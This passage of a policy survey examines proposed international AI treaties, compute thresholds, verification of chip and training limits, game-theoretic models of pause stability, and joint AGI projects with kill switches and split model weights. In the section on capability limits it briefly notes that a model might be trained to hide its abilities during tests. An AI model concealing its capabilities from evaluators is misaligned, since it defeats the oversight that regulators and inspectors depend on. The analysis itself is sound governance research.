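Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes access to chips the main reason to join the proposed treaty. His plan begins with national rules requiring companies to notify their government before a very large training run, describe how they protected their models from theft, report large data centres, and share safety test results. Governments could later add requirements, such as approval before a training run and again before the model's release.

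An International AI Agency would then align the national systems and monitor them. It could grow out of the network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. In 2024 the network included the United States, Britain, Japan and several of their allies. The agency would start with joint evaluations, then agree on safeguards, monitor compliance, and eventually try out data centre inspections. Like the IAEA, it would also help members share the technology's benefits.

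A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would enforce the agency's standards. Countries without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced AI chips, and governments could stop companies that broke the rules from accumulating them. Suppliers would give each chip a unique identity and record it in a registry. Later they would also record each change of owner, carry out random audits, and build security features into the chips.

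Belfield thinks suppliers could control AI chips more easily than nuclear equipment because fewer companies make them. Many of the steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies, while each type of dual-use product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is loose, because any country could qualify for chips by regulating its AI industry, whereas the NPT recognises no new nuclear powers. Suppliers might still refuse to sell to a country that qualifies. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying chips but probably not sufficient, because existing export controls seem to depend on other considerations too. China could therefore meet every standard and still get no advanced chips. In that case it would have little reason to join and more reason to expand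 its own chip industry, which the suppliers could not control.

Improvements in efficiency could also make the rules ineffective even if everyone complied. Belfield would apply the strictest scrutiny to systems above a threshold that would start at 10²⁶ FLOP and rise over time, so that it covered only the few largest systems. Ho and colleagues report estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a developer in 2030 could match a 10²⁶ FLOP system from 2024 with about 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the original threshold.

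A rising threshold would still help governments catch new dangers early, because the most capable systems would appear first at the five to ten companies that could afford them. But it would not stop older capabilities from spreading to everyone else. Belfield assumes that more compute will continue to drive progress, and he accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training across many sites, changed that.

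### A treaty to stop short of superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They doubt that any regulator could make superintelligence safe, because nobody yet knows how to align it. Their draft treaty would therefore stop general AI from becoming more capable, potentially for decades. People could still use existing systems and develop specialised ones, such as those for driving or medical diagnosis.

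The treaty would need almost every country to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would therefore lead a wider coalition through an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could add members. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and either country could veto its decisions.

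The limits on training have three levels:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no approval.

By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and its GPT-4 of 2023 took about 2 × 10²⁵. The treaty would have let anyone train GPT-2 without approval, but GPT-4 took about 20 times the treaty's maximum. Developers could use up to 10²³ FLOP to modify models that existed before the treaty.

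Members would have 120 days to put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared facility open to inspectors. A cluster of exactly 16 could reach the lower threshold in about a week, but would need two years to reach the upper one. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. Taiwan's chip factories would be essential to this, but Taiwan's disputed status would make signing difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest a side agreement like the one under which the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants.

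### Restricting research

The treaty would outlaw work that made general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that could help developers evade inspectors. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading AI companies employ only around 5,000 technical researchers.

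They dislike restricting research but think that limits on compute would fail without it. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and someone could train it in a week on 16 undeclared chips. If the ban on research slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, the same drop would take about 11 years. To delay it for 20 years, the ban would have to hold the improvement to a factor of about 1.26 a year.

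The technical body could respond by lowering the thresholds, but Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find, and they admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. A halt lasting decades would therefore require stopping almost all progress in a field where small teams sometimes make important discoveries. One invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, is estimated to have been worth about two years of ordinary progress.

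The plan also becomes harder to carry out the longer governments wait. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was unclear whether existing systems could contribute much to creating superintelligence. Once systems can do so, inspectors will have to monitor how people use old models as well as whether anyone is training new ones. The rising success rate of OpenAI's agents on short research tasks suggests this point may be close.

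### Violations and unequal powers

If the Executive Council approved a surprise inspection, the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Members would normally respond to a violation with trade restrictions, sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. This resembles the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, except that a treaty would define what could provoke an attack.

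A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. This rule is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the NPT, when it kept its nuclear plants. A country that left could still face an attack if it resumed the forbidden work.

Countries that were not on the Council would have much less power than the two that were. A French or Indian company would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors for a medium-sized training run in its own country. The Council could amend the treaty without the other members' consent, and those members would need its approval to buy chipmaking equipment. The NPT also has two classes of members, but it leaves civilian nuclear research to each government.

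Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects the two countries' lead in AI, and that a small council can act quickly. Other members would gain security and continued access to chips, and could negotiate for a seat. The United States and China would have to obey the same limits on training as everyone else, a stricter requirement than the NPT places on its five nuclear powers.

Either leader could still block a surprise inspection of its own sites, because the Council must approve inspections unanimously. Each would have its own intelligence services and full access to the technical body's information, so it might discover the other's violation anyway. But if the violator ignored sanctions, the other would have to choose between tolerating the violation and attacking a nuclear power. The treaty therefore doesn't solve enforcement against great powers any better than a trade ban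 does.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade leaders, and they suggest starting with measures that build confidence and transparency. However, a 10% risk might not be enough. In the two-state game described earlier, if each racer added a 10% risk of catastrophe, a government would race even against a rival that paused, unless it thought the gap between catastrophe and defeat was more than four times the gap between defeat and victory.

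### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a less severe slowdown, which it calls Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. The plan is a detailed scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion. From 2030 they let AI advance only as far as the level of top human experts. They pause development in 2035 and restart it in 2040, when they allow superintelligence, which would have arrived in 2030 without their intervention.

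In *Introducing Plan A*, a contributor to the project calls a joint system of AI regulation the "linchpin" of the plan. The two countries would share research data so that other countries can help enforce the rules. According to the blog post *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, governments and auditors would track large shipments of chips and large data centres, without trying to find every chip. The plan also aims to prevent any company or country from having exclusive control of superintelligence.

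In the scenario, the agreement comes only a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. It would be too late if progress were a year faster than the scenario assumes or if negotiations took a year longer.

Plan A also allows systems that Scher and colleagues would forbid. Their treaty would halt development before anyone built an AI system as good as the best human experts, since such a system could presumably do AI research. Under Plan A, inspectors would have to ensure that nobody used millions of copies of such systems to design a successor. In return, researchers could study much more capable systems before deciding whether to go further, and people could use them in the meantime.

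The group points to those uses to answer the objection that a halt would sacrifice AI's benefits. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers", and argued that people can enjoy the growth only if they avoid the risks. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises an interview with him, says the economy would still roughly double every year during the slowdown, and only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs by the mid-2030s. No large economy has ever grown nearly that fast, so this reply depends on the scenario's assumption that expert-level AI would be enough to produce such growth.

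Superintelligence might also bring benefits that expert-level systems could not, such as cures that human researchers had failed to find. A ten-year delay would postpone those cures, and people who died in the meantime would never receive them. Supporters of a delay have to show that it would reduce the risk of catastrophe enough to justify that loss.

Whether a halt would reduce the risk enough depends partly on how much safety researchers could achieve during it. Scher and colleagues think that a halt of about five years, the length of the formal pause in Plan A, might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would lift the restrictions only once certain conditions were met, such as researchers having a record of solving alignment problems over several years.

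## Whether compliance with limits on AI could be checked

A government that agrees to limit AI needs a way to tell whether its rivals are complying. Most proposals would have inspectors track compute, because algorithms and data are much harder to track. In nuclear inspections, the IAEA similarly tracks mainly uranium and plutonium rather than the knowledge of how to make a bomb.

### Fissile material and compute

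Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Some differences between it and compute would help inspectors, but most would not.

| | Fissile material | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Uranium ore is common, but enriching it or making plutonium takes specialised plants | The newest chips are scarce, but the world's stock keeps growing |
| Visibility | Gives off radiation and leaves traces that inspectors can sample | Gives off no radiation; satellites can spot large data centres but not small ones |
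| Suppliers | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled dual-use product | One to three companies for many of the steps in making AI chips |
| Dual use | Power, medicine and research as well as weapons | Almost any kind of work, with the same chips |
| Copying the product | Every new bomb needs more material | Anyone with a model's weights can copy them almost for free |
| Speed of change | The amount needed for a bomb has changed little in decades | The compute needed for a given capability falls every year |

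The small number of suppliers is the biggest advantage for inspectors. Ownership is also concentrated. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures that put about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. (GPUs are the chips most developers use for AI.) An agreement between those two countries could therefore cover about 90% of that performance.

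Even so, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips past American export controls between October 2024 and May 2025 by falsifying shipping papers, according to Gomes. At about $31,000 per chip, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, more than 300 times the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave uninspected.

The biggest disadvantage for checking compliance is that AI models can be copied. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free software let people run compressed versions of them on ordinary computers. Gomes also cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Even if everybody obeyed a limit on large training runs, it would not affect models that people had already downloaded.

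*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The researchers generally find the comparison sound in terms of the scale of possible harm, the strategic importance of both technologies, and their mix of civilian and military uses. They find it misleading in other respects, because AI is software, progresses much faster and comes mainly from private companies, and because governments disagree about its dangers. Several of the works therefore propose controls on chips instead of software, though some of the same researchers point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium and that a developer can release a model's weights publicly.

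Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it does not hold, because it can show which policies would fail and make radical ones easier to discuss. But the review covers only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, so the conclusion that the case is useful was likely from the start.

### What the nuclear record suggests

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is more hopeful about verification than most of these works. Baker compares inspections under non-proliferation treaties, American–Soviet and American–Russian arms limits, and nuclear test bans. For each kind of treaty, the strongest widely used inspection system had no known major failure and detected the few serious violations that governments are known to have attempted. Earlier and weaker systems missed secret nuclear plants.

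This record is encouraging but short. A system that caught only 60% of cheats would still have about a 22% chance of catching all of the first three. Any violation that no one noticed would also be missing from the record.

Baker expects AI inspections to meet three main obstacles, each of which governments have overcome before:

- **Secrecy.** The superpowers told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Under New START, a soft cover over the warheads let inspectors count them without seeing their design.
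- **Cost.** By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting the data centres that can train the largest models would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less.
- **Lack of precedent.** The IAEA first inspected only research reactors. It added other declared plants during the 1960s and began looking seriously for undeclared ones in the 1990s.

Baker argues that AI inspections would be this manageable only if researchers first develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and governments set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they can easily extend. Baker calls these preparations "tall orders", and the conclusion applies only to very large training runs on specialised chips. The IAEA took more than thirty years to expand its inspections, and its member governments strengthened them most after learning how close Iraq had come to building a nuclear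 bomb. Governments might have less time to strengthen AI inspections, and they might not get a warning before a disaster kills people.

### Layers of verification

No single method would catch every kind of cheating, so most researchers propose combining several. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, is the most extensive study. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which developers can train a model across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and armed forces use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover.

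**Chip registries.** In *Part III* of a study of AI chip security, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that an international body keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. The body would also watch chips being made and take apart about one in every thousand to look for hidden changes. These inspections would have a 63% chance of catching at least one altered chip if a government tampered with 1,000, but only about a 10% chance if it tampered with 100. A government might also move chips to a secret site and claim to have lost them.

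Inspectors at a data centre would count the chips, check how they are connected, and install cameras or other monitors. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, so that a visit reveals less. This would ease the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

**Checks on declared training runs.** Suppose a treaty between two governments forbids training runs above a certain size. During training, a developer's computers would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the program and data without revealing them. The developer would later send the program and data to a neutral data centre that both governments had inspected. Software there would confirm that they matched the commitment, test whether the run had broken the rules, and report only the result. The inspecting government could keep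 its tests secret so that the developer could not prepare for them.

**Hardware features.** These checks depend on chips or other devices that report accurately. Some AI chips already support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. New security features inside chips would take years to reach most data centres, and rivals would struggle to prove that the features had no hidden purpose. Harack and colleagues think that simpler devices attached to a data centre's network might be ready after as little as several months of focused work, but they don't know what it would cost to install them widely.

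**Intelligence and staff.** Satellites can find large building projects and power stations, and spies can look for undeclared sites. Inspectors can also interview staff, and employees might report violations themselves. Governments could set up these arrangements quickly. But people can lie, make mistakes or give away secrets, so Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement depend on staff alone.

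Very little of this was ready for use between rivals in 2026:

| Layer | What exists | What is still a proposal or research |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registries | National export controls | A shared international register |
| Data-centre inspections | Outside reviews by invitation, such as METR's at Anthropic | A treaty right to enter |
| Checks on training runs | Small demonstrations on private data | A neutral data centre, and checks on every large run |
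| Hardware features | Confidential computing on some AI chips | Network devices, and chips that could resist a great power |
| Intelligence and staff | Satellites and spies | A treaty right to interview researchers |

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They expected verification of rules on AI in weapons to remain limited even then.

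The clearest progress since then is a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) reports that they jointly inspected a program and ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data. Harack thinks AI companies and regulators could use this method widely today for commercial models, but he would not trust existing confidential computing to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. He expects a more robust system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

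If that effort began now and took the full five years, it would finish in late 2031, about two years after the United States and China sign their agreement in the Plan A scenario. Governments may not make the effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that leaders are committed to cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also recommends that experts try to defeat any proposed system, so that its designers can fix weaknesses before a hostile government finds them.

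### Why a pause may become harder to keep

Detecting a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that this time shrinks during a pause, even if neither side's AI improves, because both sides keep adding chips. A side that cheats later can therefore advance faster than it could have at the start.

Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. If the leader stops and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the follower catches up in

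(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Here G is the gap between them, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that borrowed ideas close each month. There is less to borrow as the gap narrows, so catching up takes longer than the six-month lead suggests. In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up over time, it takes 12 months.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. Under these assumptions, if both countries paused for three years, a follower that began cheating after one year would need only 8.61 months to catch up, and one that began after two years would need only 5.74 months. The leader would have that long to discover the violation and restart its own programme.

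Gan tests whether the agreement would last by giving each country a score of 2.5 if both keep it and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out successfully scores 3.2, while one that keeps waiting as its rival advances scores 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both score 1.0.

Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover an ongoing violation. Their chance of discovering it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

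m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≈ 0.383 / w

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.0556. At that level, inspectors can deter cheating only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or about 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

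| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Score from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the countries would do better to race than to pay for enough monitoring. Changing the assumptions moves this date:

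| Change to the example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both do equal, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| A country needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

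Verified safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, and so more valuable to both countries. When monitoring costs half as much, month 31.8 is only the point where the model stops applying, because by then the pause will end before a country that cheated could catch up.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the scores and the cost of monitoring for illustration and took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The scores also reflect milder risks than the rest of the model implies. When Gan uses the model's own risks, which include an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting the race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat.

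The example also assumes that overtaking the leader's paused systems is decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a leader that waits the full three years and then restarts still reaches the most advanced level first. Cheating would benefit the follower only if it could exploit its temporary lead.

Enough monitoring to deter cheating would not reliably stop it. At the start of the pause, that much monitoring would catch a cheat in time in only 32% of cases. Raising this to 90% would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as the countries would be willing to pay for. In the model, a 32% chance is enough to deter a country because it would no longer expect to gain from cheating. A government that feared permanent domination might not accept a 68% chance of missing the breakout. Inspectors might also raise false alarms. Gan assumes that every finding is true, but *Verifying International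 Agreements on AI* (2025) treats ambiguous findings as a problem that designers of an inspection system need to plan for.

Gan's main point still holds despite these doubts. A pause that works at first may later fail, and the countries might not foresee this if they watched only the gap between their best AI models. In this model, freezing the number of chips as well as AI development would keep the follower's catch-up time at 12 months.

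### What better algorithms do to compute limits

A freeze on chips would not stop people finding ways to use them more efficiently. If efficiency improves threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years. Inspectors who could easily find a data centre with 10,000 chips might miss a few racks in an office building.

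Better algorithms could also shorten the response window. In Gan's example, compute quadruples every year. If each chip also became three times as useful each year, a cheat's effective compute would grow twelvefold annually, doubling about every 3.3 months. That is close to the case in which cooperation fails at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

Baker recommends updating compute thresholds as algorithms improve. Lowering them would bring more universities and small companies under inspection, and eventually owners of gaming computers. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer chips, but that would become riskier as each chip could do more.

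Governments could instead limit what AI systems can do. One of Baker's examples is a rule requiring developers to stop training a large model if it reaches a certain level of skill at cyberattacks. Such a rule would apply however little compute the model needed. But inspectors would still have to know the model existed, and a developer might train it to hide its abilities during tests.

### Whether inspections or built-in limits are more stable

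Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of using a proposed security device attached to AI chips. In an agreement based on verification, the device would prove what a chip had done but would not restrict it. In the alternative, the device would prevent the chip from breaking the rules, for example by blocking it from training a model above a certain size. Most or all of the member states would have to approve any change to those rules.

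Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips themselves. Any member could leave it at once, but the others could respond just as quickly. With enforcement by chips, a government might secretly learn to disable the restrictions on its own chips while its rivals' chips remained restricted. It could then block any change to the rules and build up a long lead.

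The size of that lead affects how much a government gains by cheating first. Suppose winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the current balance of power, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing. Without any risk of catastrophe, cheating with a 75% chance of winning would be worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 times as much as keeping the current balance, so a risk above about 11% would deter the government. If cheating gave it a 90% chance, the risk would have to be above about 26%.

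Limits built into chips would still have an advantage if cheating could do decisive damage within hours, before anyone could respond. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this is currently plausible. Built-in limits would also make a promise harder to break later, which could reassure a state that expects to fall behind. An agreement that rivals can easily leave does little to solve the commitment problem that Fearon describes.

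Part of Aarne and Petrie's reasoning about verification also applies to sharing the technology itself, though they do not make that comparison. A country that shared its research could not take it back if the recipient left the agreement, and the recipient would then need less time to build a lead. Harack and colleagues think this kind of misuse is the main limit on agreements to transfer knowledge or chips, and that better verification would help only slightly.

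In Gan's model, a follower six months behind the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader. Giving the follower more chips could therefore leave the leader too little time to respond to a breakout, which is another reason for caution. But Fearon notes that sharing the sources of new strength may prevent an attack.

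## Proposals for a joint international project to build AI

Countries could build advanced AI in a joint project and ban or restrict similar work elsewhere, which would let them share the AI without each getting its own copy. MacAskill argues for such a project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). A project with a temporary monopoly could slow down during an intelligence explosion without letting a rival overtake it, and he thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. Shared control would also keep any one country from commanding superintelligence alone, which matters more if the first AGI project could become a world government.

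An inspectorate would leave rival developers in place, each with a lead to protect. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) adds that inspecting a finished system may be too late, because a model could acquire dangerous abilities during training. The paper concludes that all advanced development must happen in one place, because overseers would need constant access and the power to abort a training run. But overseers could work inside several laboratories, so the need for constant access doesn't show that there should be only one.

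### CERN, Intelsat and MAGIC

Some proposals for a joint project are modeled on CERN, the physics laboratory that twelve countries founded in 1954. CERN lets scientists share machines that few countries could afford alone. Its openness would suit safety research, but an AGI laboratory that published its methods would help its rivals.

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar prefer the example of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. They expect AGI, like satellites, to be used mainly for commerce and less for science or war. Hausenloy and his co-authors propose a consortium called MAGIC, which would be a closed monopoly.

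| | CERN | Intelsat | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Basic research | A commercial network with political value | Safe advanced AI |
| Ownership | Member states pay for it | Members invested and received returns | Member states would support it and share the benefits |
| Membership | Mostly European countries | The United States and its allies at first, then most of the world | Any country, though few might take part in the research |
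| Results | Published | Shared among members | Secret until vetted |
| Rival projects | Allowed | Members at first agreed to use a single system | Illegal above a compute limit |

### A single legal developer

MAGIC's members would forbid all other training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as Scher and colleagues' later draft treaty. Cloud computing companies would enforce the limit, since they already track the size of their customers' training runs. Members would also control exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train the most advanced models.

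The consortium would start with systems no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. It would then increase their capabilities slowly, and stop whenever it could not prove that the next system was safe. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would undergo strict background checks and promise not to do similar work after they left. The site would be somewhere neutral, such as Singapore. Members would share the benefits, beginning with medical and scientific discoveries from specialised AI.

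The paper acknowledges several weaknesses. A single laboratory might find fewer good ideas than many competing ones, so MAGIC could become a network of up to nine laboratories. Research on safer designs might also be dangerous if it leaked. For example, a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model could make the largest models far more capable. Secrets also become harder to keep as more countries take part, so the paper suggests that many countries could join the ban while only a few joined the research.

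Hausenloy and colleagues don't say how to persuade governments to accept the ban or what laws would enforce it. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same consortium with a global cap on compute, which would face the same detection and enforcement problems as any halt. If MAGIC failed to stop outside projects, it would lose its monopoly and the time that monopoly gives it to be careful.

### How Intelsat shared control

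In the early 1960s the United States led in communications satellites and could have built a global network alone. But it was behind the Soviet Union in the wider space race, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success that would impress developing countries. His government also feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a monopoly network that mainly served rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other nations on a global system.

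Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. Members invested money and paid to use the network. In return they received satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technology. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, partly because the formula counted long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii. A 17% cap on the votes of new members helped guarantee that the American share would never fall below 50.5%.

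However, fourteen kinds of important decision required the United States' votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European support. For decisions about budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

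Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. It chose geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, over the lower-flying kind that AT&T had planned. Geostationary satellites could work with simpler ground stations, which made the network more useful to poor countries and to American forces abroad. Forethought concludes that an international project can influence which technology gets built, as well as who owns it.

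The United States had secured speed and early control by promising to renegotiate later. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and the terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and let members set up regional networks. Competition from those networks, and later from fibre-optic cables, weakened Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

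This history shows that a leading country can choose to share control of an important technology and agree on the terms with its allies in two years. But the negotiators of 1964 all expected the American lead to shrink, which made it easier for the United States to promise to give up some of its votes. A country in the middle of an intelligence explosion might expect its lead to grow, and Forethought acknowledges that such a country would then have less reason to make this kind of promise. Communications satellites also couldn't help their owner overpower the other members, and armed forces built separate networks for secret work.

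In other ways, AGI looks easier to share. The United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its most advanced chips, so its allies have more bargaining power than they had in 1964. The possible profits are also so large that even a small share could be worth having.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's 2026 design has nine founding countries. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would join because they are essential to the chip supply chain. The project would hire one or more AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence.

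Under the draft treaty, a member could allow a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only with the project's permission and checks that the new model wasn't learning to automate AI research. This limit is a thousand times MAGIC's. The terms would be interim, with permanent ones due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

| Owner | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
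| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

A country is in good standing if it has stopped training frontier models and has not attacked a member. Half of the 10% would be divided equally among these countries and half in proportion to population. If all 193 members of the United Nations qualified, India, with about 18% of the world's people, would get about 0.9%. The eight smaller founders would average almost 1.9% each. MacAskill calls the choice of founders unjust to most of the world's population, but he doubts that the United States would accept less influence than he gives it.

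### Who could decide what

Voting power would depend on equity, but companies and individuals would have no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, publishing its weights or setting its basic values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

| Situation | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone supports an ordinary decision | 52% is more than half | It passes |
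| The United States alone opposes a major decision | Everyone else has 48%, less than 66.7% | It fails |
| Four founders oppose a major decision | Six of the nine must agree, and only five do | It fails |
| Every country outside the founding group opposes a major decision | The nine founders have 52% + 15% = 67% | It passes |

If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, any four could stop a major decision with only 7.5% of the equity between them. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that the plan is more acceptable to Washington and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy if the partners have real influence over a few decisions and the United States runs the project from day to day.

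The partners' veto depends on the rule that two-thirds of the founders must agree. This rule is in MacAskill's summary of the design but not in the draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. Under the treaty's wording, the United States would need another 14.7% of the votes. It could overrule all eight of its partners by getting those votes from countries outside the founding group, which would hold up to 33%.

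Sales to companies could weaken the partners further. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the United States would have 52 / 77, or 67.5%, of them. It could then make even major decisions alone, unless the treaty counted the two-thirds majority as a share of all equity. A final treaty could easily fix both problems, but much depends on such details, and negotiators might settle them in a hurry.

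### Kill switches and split weights

Voting rules would mean little if the United States took over the data centres once they had produced AGI. To guard against this, MacAskill suggests putting half of the computing power in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model weights so that unlocking them required at least six of the nine founders.

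A technique called secret sharing could do this. Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three governments should be able to recover it. The project draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives the governments the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two governments can use their points to redraw the line and find the key where it crosses the vertical axis. A government with only one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six governments out of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

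Splitting the key protects stored weights better than weights in use. A model can't run until a computer decrypts it, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy the model or keep it running. If the founders unlocked a model for use in an American data centre, the United States might no longer need their consent to keep using it.

Kill switches could still help, but the United States might refuse to let other governments shut down its machines, as MacAskill admits in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the note. He offers an alternative from Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the partners owned half the chips and destroyed them all, the United States would still have the other half. If its compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would recover the loss in that time. The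 partners could slow the recovery by withholding chipmaking equipment, but Forethought notes that the United States would depend on them less once it had enough chips to develop AGI.

### Why governments might join

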